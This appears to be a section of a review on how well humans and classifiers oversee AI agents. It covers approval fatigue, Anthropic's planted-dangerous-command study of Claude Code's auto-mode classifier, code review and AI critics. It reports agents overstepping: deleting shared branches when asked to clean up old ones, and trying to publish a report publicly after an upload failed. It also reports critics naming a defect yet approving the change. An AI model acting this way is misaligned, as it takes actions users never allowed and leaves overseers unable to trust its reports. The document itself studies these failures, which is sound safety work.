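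The benefit of breaks is much less clear at work. European rules limit how long baggage screeners may look at images without a break, typically to about 20 minutes, but screeners who could work for an hour caught as many projected threats as those under the usual limit and felt more engaged. In the English mammography data, experts were more willing to call women back after a break, and they raised more false alarms with no measured gain in cancers found. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues therefore recommend uninterrupted sessions, with the experts choosing the length.

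Short shifts make most sense for a live feed, where reviewers can't go back to what they missed. Half an hour is a reasonable starting point, given Mackworth's results. For documents that stay on the screen, there is little evidence for a fixed limit, and letting reviewers stop when they want to seems better. An employer can test either rule by planting errors and comparing the share that reviewers catch early and late in a session.

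Rotation combines a break from one task with the start of another, and none of these studies measured the two separately. Sharpe and colleagues list rotation among the measures that still need testing. Prendez (2026), in *Vigilance Decrement Measurement, Prediction, and Intervention Design in Safety-Critical Environments*, reviewed 52 studies of 18 kinds of remedy and placed breaks and changes of task among the most sustainable in practice. That judgment concerns feasibility and doesn't show how many more signals people catch.

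Whether more active work helps reviewers stay attentive depends on the activity. Motivation and interest help, and the complex monitoring task held people's attention better than the simple one. But people who were kept busy steering and managing fuel monitored less well. The activity should therefore make the reviewer engage with the output itself, for instance by working out one figure from the source, rather than occupy her with something else.

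Feedback has a clearer measured effect. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* describes an 18-minute task in which some people received regular feedback on their performance. Sensitivity fell by 1.09 standard deviations without feedback and by 0.40 with it, and people with feedback also maintained their hit rate. The task was short, and false alarms may have been too rare in parts of the data to measure sensitivity well, but the hit rate doesn't depend on false alarms. To give reviewers such feedback on AI outputs, an employer needs items with known answers, which again requires seeding errors or carefully reviewing a sample a second time.

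Accountability could make a reviewer care about faults that don't affect her. Experiments have found that it increases engagement and reduces some biases, but usually with an authority figure present, and few reviewers work beside one. Knowing that someone will score the results is also not enough, since volunteers' performance declined in vigilance experiments even though they knew researchers were recording it.

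The incentive argument suggests holding reviewers accountable for the check as well as the outcome. At 0.5% prevalence, a reviewer who approves 1,000 outputs unread lets through five faults, and her employer may never hear of any of them. Suppose she has to note the source passage that supports each key figure, and a colleague audits one output in ten. If she loses $10 whenever the audit finds a check missing, a check that costs her $1 is worth making, however rare the faults are. The audit can show that she looked up the source, but not that she paid attention to the rest of the page.

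## Approving a coding agent's commands

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out programming tasks by itself. It reads a project's files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. It does this by running commands on the computer, and a wrong command can wipe a database or publish a password. Many agents therefore pause and show the developer an approval prompt, which displays the next action and asks whether to allow it. Reviewing the finished code can't replace this check, because a leaked password leaves no trace in the code.

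Approval prompts pile up because even a small task takes many steps. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for approval before every file change and command, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Fixing a login page might take eight prompts: four for editing files, one for installing a package and three for running tests. Over a day, that adds up to dozens or hundreds. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one developer said that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster.

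### Approval fatigue

When requests come this often, people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Developers call this approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approve 97% of prompts for individual actions but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. Many users also avoid the prompts. About half of those who work at the command line have written standing rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off.

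Even a careful reviewer can have a high approval rate. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of commands. Developers' accounts of their own habits are better evidence of carelessness. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno's questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The real share may be higher, since few people like to admit this.

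Being careful about code doesn't seem to carry over to commands. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, of whom 105 said they carefully review most or all of the code their agents write. Of these 105, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who knew of security incidents involving agents were more likely to do so than those who didn't (70% against 43%), even after the researchers allowed for how much each group used agents.

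### One dangerous command per session

None of these figures measures how many dangerous commands people let through. To find out, Anthropic had a research firm pay 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

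The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic published how many commands only one of the two blocked, so the rest of the table can be worked out by subtraction.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
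| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers to the classifier raises the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because they caught just 6 of the 116 commands the classifier let through, about 5%. With so few cases, the testers' true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%, but even 11% would bring the joint rate only to about 90%.

If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. Perhaps the commands that got past the classifier looked less alarming, which made them harder for people to catch too. A second check adds most when it misses different items from the first, but these two checks tended to miss the same ones.

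The testers also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate didn't change.

### How far to trust the numbers

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the results supported a change it was about to make. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that a classifier is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but he points to the 11% it missed and wants more independent confirmation of the company's safety claims. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is so wide that a repeat of the test would probably also favor the classifier, but the size of the gap in ordinary work is much less certain.

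The testers had nothing at stake because the code wasn't theirs, and some may have reasoned that nobody would mind if a test machine got wiped. In Salerno's survey, 31% of practitioners said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. But people usually try harder when they know someone is evaluating them, so the testers could have been either more or less careful than usual.

The experiment also covered only one kind of fault. A clearly dangerous command is probably easier for a classifier to catch than an action that is dangerous only because the user didn't want it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test on 52 actions from real sessions in which the agent had overstepped. The classifier missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. In one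 incident from the company's log, a developer asked the agent to "clean up old branches", and it set about deleting the shared copies too. The developer knows what she meant by her request, so people might do better against the classifier on such cases.

Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers blocked harmless commands (false alarms). If they blocked 3%, the share of prompts that ordinary users reject, their sensitivity (d') was about 0.8, which is poor. If they blocked only 0.1%, their sensitivity was about 2.0 and their criterion (c) was 2.1, which is very strict. In that case, they would have been fairly good at telling dangerous commands from safe ones but would hardly ever have blocked a command.

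Anthropic also reports data from real use. It had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June 2026. The model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. The sample included only flagged sessions from users who had agreed to share their data, and these users may have chosen the mode themselves. If blocking a command can get a session flagged, the classifier group would also include extra harmless sessions, which would lower its percentage. The comparison supports the direction of the experiment's result but adds little evidence about the size of the effect.

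### Why the testers approved

Even early in a session, the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands. Time on task can't explain those early misses, though it may explain some of the later drop in detection. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the drop comes from comparing different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who click fastest.

*Habituation*, a weakening response to something repeated, could explain both the low start and the fall, because many testers had presumably clicked through such prompts before. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) found a similar change over months among 400 people who reviewed code from AI agents. Between the first and last tenths of their reviews, their approval rate rose from 28% to 42% and their comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell over the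 same period. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the best explanation, but they had no measure of the code's quality, and approvals could also have risen because the agents' code improved.

The rarity of dangerous prompts could also explain why testers missed this one. Only one prompt in 50 was dangerous, and at rates like this 2%, people in the airport experiments needed more evidence before reporting a target and spent less time searching. Divided attention could have contributed too, since the testers' main job was coding, much as Parasuraman's volunteers had an aircraft to steer. Some testers may have read the command without knowing what it would do. Showing it to them again afterwards would have distinguished them from those who hadn't read it.

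People can do much better under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant as it took 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 60% of those seven. But they had no other work to do, they finished in under two and a half minutes, over a third of the actions exceeded the request, and the prompts used plain language. Any of these differences could account for the better result. The faults were also different in kind, and someone who approved $12 of travel insurance they hadn't requested may have been happy to buy it.

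Anthropic's study can't separate these causes because they all occurred together. A better design would randomly vary how many prompts come before the dangerous one, how many other prompts are dangerous, and whether the tester has anything else to do.

### Plans and commands

The difference between rejecting 39% of plans and 3% of commands is probably due partly to attention, but users also have more reason to reject plans. A safe plan may still not be what the developer wants. Sending it back wastes little effort because the work hasn't started, whereas refusing a command delays a job she is waiting for.

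Plans also contain the information a reviewer needs to judge them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in real products show only a bare command on one line, the least informative form in use. The effect of a command often depends on files that the prompt doesn't show. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 incident reports, found that the user's review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt was too uninformative to judge. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, developers who inspect marked changes in code were less likely to approve several of the riskier kinds of action without checking, which may mean that having something concrete to review helps.

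A third reason is what developers look for. In the same survey, 65% said they step in when an agent has misunderstood the task and 51% when it changes more than they asked, but only 34% when it is about to run a risky command. They seem to watch for whether the agent is doing what they wanted, and a plan shows this directly. Experienced users appear to supervise this way even when they aren't prompted. They let Claude Code approve more of its own steps but interrupt it more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*.

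This suggests moving the developer's approval from commands to plans, as some agents already do. She then makes one decision she is equipped to make instead of 50 she isn't. But agents don't always stick to the plan. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude was supposed to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. A developer could have read the plan with complete attention and found nothing wrong, so something still has to check the individual commands.

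### Screening by a classifier

Anthropic's "auto mode" for Claude Code replaces most approval prompts with checks by a classifier. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), new interactive sessions now start in this mode on every plan. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run without a check, as do edits inside the project, which the developer can undo. The classifier checks all other actions against the user's requests. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so they can't lead it to a bad decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the approval prompts return.

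The classifier works in two stages. In the earlier test, the quick first stage missed 6.6% of the real oversteps and flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. The slower second stage rechecks only the flagged actions, which cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic accepted the extra misses because constant false alarms would bring back the interruptions. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default.

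A classifier doesn't get bored, but it can still lack the information it needs to judge a command. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a routine command that normally deletes only old build files, but in one project also deletes the source code because of a setting in a file it refers to. The text of the command is the same in both cases, so neither a person nor a classifier could tell them apart by reading it. The researchers' system runs each command in a sealed copy of the project, lists what changed, and has a model judge the result before anything becomes permanent. On tasks with this kind of hidden harm, 8% ended in harm under this system, compared with at least 35% under six existing systems. One of the six was auto mode, though with another company's model as its classifier. A human reviewer could also judge a command from a list of the files it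 deleted.

Giving people fewer prompts evidently doesn't by itself make them strict about those that remain. In one condition of Yan's experiment, a model cleared eight harmless actions and left people to decide on the other ten, including all seven that were out of bounds. They approved 46% of the seven, compared with 40% among people who decided on all 18 actions. In another condition, people set standing rules beforehand. Most of the rules they chose were "ask me", and when the assistant then asked, they approved two-thirds of the out-of-bounds actions. A session with 18 actions may be too short for fatigue to matter, though. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request and finds by calculation that sending her more actions can make oversight less safe.

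### Proposals for supporting the reviewer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the problem is more fundamental than fatigue, because developers who mostly approve an agent's work lose track of the project and get out of practice at doing the work themselves, until "oversight degrades the overseer". The paper also warns of a feedback loop if companies treat approvals as a sign of success when they train agents, since tired reviewers will reward summaries that are pleasant to skim.

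To the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to assess, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. They respond to proposals for better explanations by noting that users rarely study explanations, which can also be wrong. They are unconvinced that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary, partly because training on human preferences relies on the same weakened judgment. Their position paper doesn't test the remedies it proposes.

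Several remedies reduce the demands on the reviewer's attention. Developers can let the agent act without approval within set limits, have software check whatever requires no judgment, and let the agent finish a logical unit of work before showing all the changes together. This fits well with the evidence on plans and prompts. Batch review works only for reversible actions, since it comes too late for a deleted database.

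Other remedies make approval take more effort, for example by asking the reviewer to record her own view before she sees the agent's proposal, or to state what assumption her approval rests on. At 100 prompts a day, she would soon answer without thinking. Mitchell and colleagues suggest such questions for high-stakes moments, and they probably work only if those moments are rare.

They would also monitor reviewers by tracking whether they spend less time on each decision or disagree less often, and by planting known errors. A missed error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. Anthropic's experiment in effect tested this planting, with one planted command per session. If each miss had triggered a break, 86% of the testers would have been sent for one, so an employer would need results from many sessions to tell a tired reviewer from a typical one. The paper acknowledges that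 such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure. For example, a developer whose employer times her decisions can leave each prompt open for ten seconds without reading it.

The remaining proposals concern how organisations arrange the work, and include enforced breaks, rotation, shared shifts for long tasks, regular practice without AI and an end to targets that reward the quantity of output. Mitchell and colleagues also want to separate roles, so that whoever approves an action doesn't benefit from its approval. This separation is mostly missing with coding agents, because the developer who answers the prompt is also the person waiting for the task to finish. Having a colleague answer every prompt would take far too much time. A colleague's review is more realistic for the few commands that affect live systems, where Anthropic still recommends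 that a person review what Claude does.

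## Programmers checking a coding agent's finished work

A developer who reviews finished code is better placed to catch problems than one who answers approval prompts, because the code stays on the screen, it does nothing until she accepts it, and she can run it on any input. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people use these advantages.

The study's analysis covered 36 people aged 19 to 35 who knew at least basic Python. Each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task, contained a silent defect that passed the required test in another, and visibly failed the required test in the third, where a comment explained the problem. Participants knew the test covered only basic functions and could miss unmet requirements. They could reread the requirements,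 edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent, and they moved on when they were satisfied.

Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with a usable result (39%). The table lists the six defects and participants' average confidence, on a scale of 1 to 5, that their final code met every requirement.

| Task | What the faulty code did | Input that reveals it | Fixed | Confidence |
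|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class times | Merged back-to-back classes | A class that starts exactly when another ends | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Attendance | Listed each member in only one class | A member who attends two classes | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Equipment | Kept a machine's first listed reading, not its latest | Readings out of order | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Waiting list | Kept a member's first listed request, not the earliest | An earlier request further down the list | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
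| Tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | Tags that differ only in capitals | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Billing | Ignored refunds | A charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

### Where the checks went wrong

Few participants relied on the required test alone. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants did further checking in 65 of the 71 tasks. In 40 tasks, they checked something relevant to the task's requirements, and in 35 the check produced evidence that revealed the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 tasks and fixed it in 26. Participants fixed another two defects without going through these stages.

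In the billing task, a participant could check the code and still miss the bug. Suppose a gym charges a member $50 and later refunds it. The balance should be zero, but the faulty code ignores the refund and returns $50. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its work would not necessarily reveal this. Testing a cancelled charge would be more relevant, but the code handled cancellations correctly. The participant had to test a refund or notice the mistake while reading the code.

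A test is diagnostic if its result depends on whether the suspected fault is present. In 29 of the 43 failed tasks, participants either did only general checks, such as rerunning an example (23 tasks), or relied on the required test alone (six tasks). In five more, the participant tested for a different problem. In another five, the participant produced output that revealed the defect but didn't realise what it meant. In the last four, the participant recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it.

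Most failures came from not working out what to test. Participants who checked something relevant fixed the defect 65% of the time. Telling people to run such checks might not work as well, because better programmers may be better at both choosing tests and finding faults. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, so some failures were probably due to a lack of knowledge rather than attention. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

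### Confidence, time and activity

Participants were usually confident about code that was still faulty. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence 4 or 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 when participants had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't. A company that required a second review only when the first reviewer's confidence was 3 or lower would have reviewed only nine of the 43 faulty programs again.

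Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, so the figures don't show that five more minutes of reading would have helped participants catch the defects they missed.

People who fixed the defect also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Typing speed and the distance they moved the cursor made no difference, and neither eye movements nor heart rate reliably separated catches from misses. This makes it hard to monitor reviewers by counting what they do. If tasks had been approved whenever someone did any checking beyond the required test, 65 of the 71 would have been approved, and 37 of those 65 ended with the defect still in the code.

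A reviewer's sense of her own effort may be slightly more useful if she compares it with her usual effort. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they fixed the defect. However, they gave these ratings afterwards, so finding the defect may have convinced them that they had been thorough.

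### After a visible failure

Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure by the agent, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The failure may have made them more suspicious of the agent's next piece of work, and one success may have been enough to restore their trust.

The evidence for this is thin. Only six people contributed to the second figure. The tasks also differed in difficulty, though the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. Participants fixed about 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round, so 50% is not a large improvement. Most of the contrast comes from the very low figure after a correct task.

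Participants improved more between rounds, when the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. After the first round, they were all told how their solutions had performed, so the study can't separate the effect of this feedback from that of practice. They did extra checks about as often as before, but more of those checks concerned the task's requirements. One participant said that failing a task had made him suspect a trap in the questions. Developers at work have less reason to expect a trap, and silent defects are probably much rarer there than in this experiment, where the rate was one in three. If rarity affects code review as it affects visual search, developers would catch a smaller share of these defects.

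### Activity logs and summaries

Many agents provide a log of their steps and a summary of the result, which should help reviewers find errors. But reviewers may overlook an error in a long log, and a short summary may leave it out. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, examined this problem in three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

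In the first study, participants gave the agent several tasks at once and checked its work using the ordinary log of text and screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. In another task, a participant believed the agent had put three items in a shopping cart because the log said so, although the cart in the browser contained two. Participants found the logs long and repetitive.

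The second study tested three kinds of summary. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between formats, so some of the gap may come from how hard they were. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable, but an agent can follow a reasonable process and still make a mistake, such as copying the wrong price from the right page.

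For the third study, the researchers built an interface that linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant part of the log. Participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary log, and half the answers were wrong. The table's figures for errors caught and correct answers rejected were calculated from the published averages.

| | Ordinary log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
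| Correct decisions (of 48) | 35 (73%) | 37 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught (of 24) | 13 | 13 |
| Correct answers rejected (of 24) | 2 | 0 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People found errors faster with the new interface, but they didn't find more. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms. Participants who missed an error became more confident that the answer was right. With so few participants, all these differences are uncertain, and the true effect on speed could be zero. Participants could use the browser to redo the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the interfaces.

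The interface put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent had met according to its own log, so the tick was wrong whenever the log was. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think the ticks may have contributed to reviewers' false confidence. One untested remedy would be to leave the boxes empty and have the reviewer tick each requirement after looking at the source.

Participants liked the list of assumptions, which can show them things that are easy to overlook in a log. For the aquarium, the agent had assumed that the family didn't qualify for the cheaper tickets sold to state residents, and only two people in the first study had noticed. Reviewers can check each assumption on such a list, whereas a summary of the steps mainly reassures them that the agent did something sensible.

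### Longer looks at AI-labelled code

If reviewers trust finished work too easily, a label saying that AI wrote it might make them more careful. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated. Some participants saw each passage with the label and others saw it without, so differences in the code can't explain the results.

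Participants looked at labelled passages for longer. The label made little difference for short, simple code, but for one complex passage of 25 lines it added about 15 seconds, or 60%. The label did not change how far their eyes jumped between stops. Khojah and colleagues treat shorter jumps as a sign of closer reading, so they conclude that participants spent more time on the labelled code without reviewing it more thoroughly.

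That conclusion rests on an indirect measure, since someone can think harder about a line without moving her eyes differently. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers did not measure how many of these the participants found, so we don't know whether the extra time helped. It may not have, since some radiologists looked straight at the gorilla without noticing it.

How some participants used the label may matter more than how long they looked. It included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and seven people treated that prompt as a requirement, going back and forth to check the code against it. The researchers recommend making prompts available to reviewers on demand. Without some record of what the developer wanted, a reviewer often can't tell whether code is right, even if they can judge whether it is tidy.

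Records from real projects are also hard to interpret. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of AI-written pull requests (proposed changes to a shared project), but someone may have read those changes without leaving a comment. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), the number of comments human reviewers wrote per thousand changed lines in open-source AI projects had fallen by June 2026 to 36% of its early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and 46% for other changes. Reviewers may be paying less attention, but they would also comment less if the code had fewer obvious problems.

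### Tests aimed at named requirements

The billing example suggests a better way to check. The reviewer takes one requirement at a time, asks how the code might violate it, and chooses an input that would give a different result if it did. To check that refunds reduce the balance, she could enter a $50 charge and a $50 refund. Writing down the expected answer, zero, before running the code makes a wrong result harder to overlook. In five of the 35 tasks where participants had produced evidence of a wrong result, they overlooked it.

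Dissanayake and colleagues observed this kind of checking but didn't assign it to anyone, so whether instructing programmers to do it helps is untested. The checking also depends on a good list of requirements. Participants in the experiment had a full written brief, but in real projects many requirements exist only in someone's head, so reviewers may not check them.

A developer could save time by asking an AI model to write the tests, but then she has to judge whether the tests are right. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) examines how well programmers do this. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result. The researchers gave 86 Python programmers short functions with AI-written assertions and asked whether each assertion was correct. The programmers recognised 74% of the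 correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident about both. These rates correspond to a sensitivity (d') of about 0.6, which is poor.

One of the paper's examples shows why the task is hard. A function should report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given limit. The AI-written assertion compares each number with the others but skips pairs with equal values. For the list 3, 3 and 10 with a limit of 1, the right answer is yes because the two 3s are zero apart, but the assertion would reject it. The assertion also checks nothing when the function returns no.

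Written explanations of the assertions didn't improve judgments overall. Poor explanations led to worse judgments than good ones, and people who read them were more confident than people who saw no explanation (4.25 versus 3.99 out of 5). The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models probably write fewer bad ones, but that wouldn't make people better at catching those that remain.

A reviewer who uses AI-written tests may do better with concrete examples than with general rules. She can easily see that a $50 charge and a $50 refund should leave a balance of zero, while an assertion about every possible list of charges takes more work to check. It also seems wise for her to choose the requirements and expected results herself and let the model write the code that runs the tests.

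### Smaller changes and time for reading

Khojah and colleagues recommend limiting the size of AI-generated changes and submitting them for review early, before they grow complex. The reviewer would then have fewer requirements to keep in mind. Small changes would not be enough by themselves, because each defect in *Looks Fine to Me* was in a single short function and reviewers still missed most of them. Splitting a change can also hide a fault that arises only when two parts work together, so someone still has to test the whole change.

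In *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026), researchers and professional developers designed a tool that breaks a large change into chunks for the reviewer and marks each line and file by risk. The team included staff from JetBrains, which makes programming tools. Of 43 practitioners who watched an animated demonstration, 63% expected the tool to reduce their overall effort.

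Nobody used the tool to look for faults, so we don't know whether it helps reviewers catch more of them. People also liked the Microsoft interface, but they caught no more errors with it than with the log it was meant to improve. Marking risky lines could also draw attention away from unmarked ones, as the outlines of nerves and arteries did in one of the surgical experiments. Dividing a change into chunks without marking the risks would avoid this problem.

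Reviewers also need enough time to read and think. A minimum review time is easy to enforce but, as with approval prompts, it doesn't guarantee that anyone reads. A company would do better to schedule time for specific work, such as running one diagnostic test for each important requirement. Counting how many reviews people finish per hour discourages the pauses that accompanied successful checks.

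### AI critics

An AI critic is a model that reads another model's output and points out possible faults. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version at OpenAI. Its critics found more bugs than people paid to review code, and judges preferred the critics' comments in 63% of cases with naturally occurring errors. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless, but they sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a critic found about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

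Newer critics still miss many faults in code that passes the obvious tests. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 changes that AI agents had made to Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed a standard benchmark's ordinary tests, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong, mostly because those changes failed stricter tests. The critics could read the project and run code. Depending on the model and its effort setting, they accepted between 45% and 78% of the wrong changes and rejected between 6% and 20% of the correct ones.

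The strongest model, Opus, did best at its high-effort setting, where it rejected 30 of the 55 wrong changes and 2 of the 35 correct ones. Its sensitivity was about 1.7 and its criterion about 0.7, which means it distinguished wrong changes from correct ones fairly well but leaned toward accepting changes. The paper's three authors conclude that no setting was a strong safeguard, even though two of them work on a tool that relies on AI reviewers.

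These figures may make the critics look worse than they are, because some of the acceptances counted as mistakes were probably reasonable. The researchers later had a model judge whether each failing test checked something that the original request required. The tests clearly did so for only 6 of the 55 wrong changes, and apparently did not for 32. Opus at high effort accepted just one of the 6, though that is too small a sample for a reliable catch rate.

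The critics sometimes described a fault and approved the change anyway. Across all models and settings, they rejected wrong changes 205 times and accepted them 290 times, and in 111 of those acceptances they named the defect that made the change wrong in their comments. A developer who looks only at the verdict would get a warning in 41% of these cases, while one who also reads the comments on approved changes would see the defect or a rejection in 64%. She would still have to pick out the important remark from the others, and she would also spend time reading comments on sound changes.

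Using two different critics would catch a few more faults. Opus at medium effort rejected 29 of the wrong changes, and Haiku, a much cheaper model, rejected 27 at high effort. Both rejected 22 of the same changes, so together they rejected 34. False alarms would also rise, from 2 with Opus alone to as many as 6 with both. Running the same critic twice looks less useful, since Opus gave the same verdict on all 20 changes it reviewed again.

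Critics also need to know what the code is supposed to do. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small tests with one planted bug in each of five functions. Claude found every textbook bug, such as a mistake in the rule for leap years. When the bugs broke rules specific to a field and critics had no specification, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and the model. Five functions are too few to estimate a typical rate, but it is clear why critics failed, since a critic that doesn't know a company's refund policy can't tell whether the code follows it.

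The quality of the evidence matters too. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) had AI reviewers judge the work of coding agents. When given organised evidence that nobody had checked, the reviewers caught more defects but also rejected more sound work, as they would if they had simply become readier to reject work. When the researchers added results from the official tests, five of the six reviewers improved on both counts. Most new code has no official tests, so this result shows the best that reviewers could do with good evidence rather than what a company should expect.

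### Using a critic's comments

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed code, sometimes starting from a review by ChatGPT. They kept 89% of the issues ChatGPT raised and focused on the parts of the code it had flagged, possibly neglecting the rest. The automated review saved them no time and did little to help them find serious faults.

Developers on real projects are much less accepting of AI review comments. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) analysed 31,073 comments from an AI review tool and developers' replies to them. Developers accepted 36% of the comments and rejected 56%, often because a comment was mistaken, redundant or outside the purpose of the change. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that projects adopted 17% of AI suggestions, compared with 57% of suggestions from people. A rejected comment may still be right,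 since developers misjudge code too. But if most comments seem useless, developers will probably start to skim them and miss the valuable ones.

People add the most when they catch an AI system's mistakes, but AI help tends to be weakest there. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 items about which the AI model was unsure. One form of AI help raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points when the model was right. When it was wrong, the gain was about 5 points and could have been due to chance. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, found that people made the best use of a correct model when they saw both its reasoning and its judgment. Seeing only search results didn't help people when the model was right or hurt them when it was wrong, perhaps because they ignored the results.

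A developer could therefore test the most important requirements herself before reading the critic's comments. Her choice of tests would not depend on what the critic had flagged, and she would be less likely to treat unflagged code as approved. None of these studies tested this order. It takes longer than starting from the critic's comments, so it makes most sense for code that could do serious harm.

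The comments are most useful when the developer can verify them quickly. In the study by Shen and colleagues, 216 of 232 rejections included a specific input and its result, or a command the critic had run. The developer can repeat that test to see whether the program behaves as described, but she still has to decide whether the behaviour breaks a requirement. The critics often got this wrong. Of their 27 rejections of correct changes, 18 described a real flaw that was also present in the project's official fix.

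## Clinicians and teachers checking an AI's judgment

A programmer who doubts an AI critic's comment can run the code, but a clinician usually has no such test at hand. A radiologist who sees a box that an AI drew on a mammogram, or a physician who reads the AI's label "abnormal" beside a heart recording, has to judge the same evidence the AI had, often already knowing its answer.

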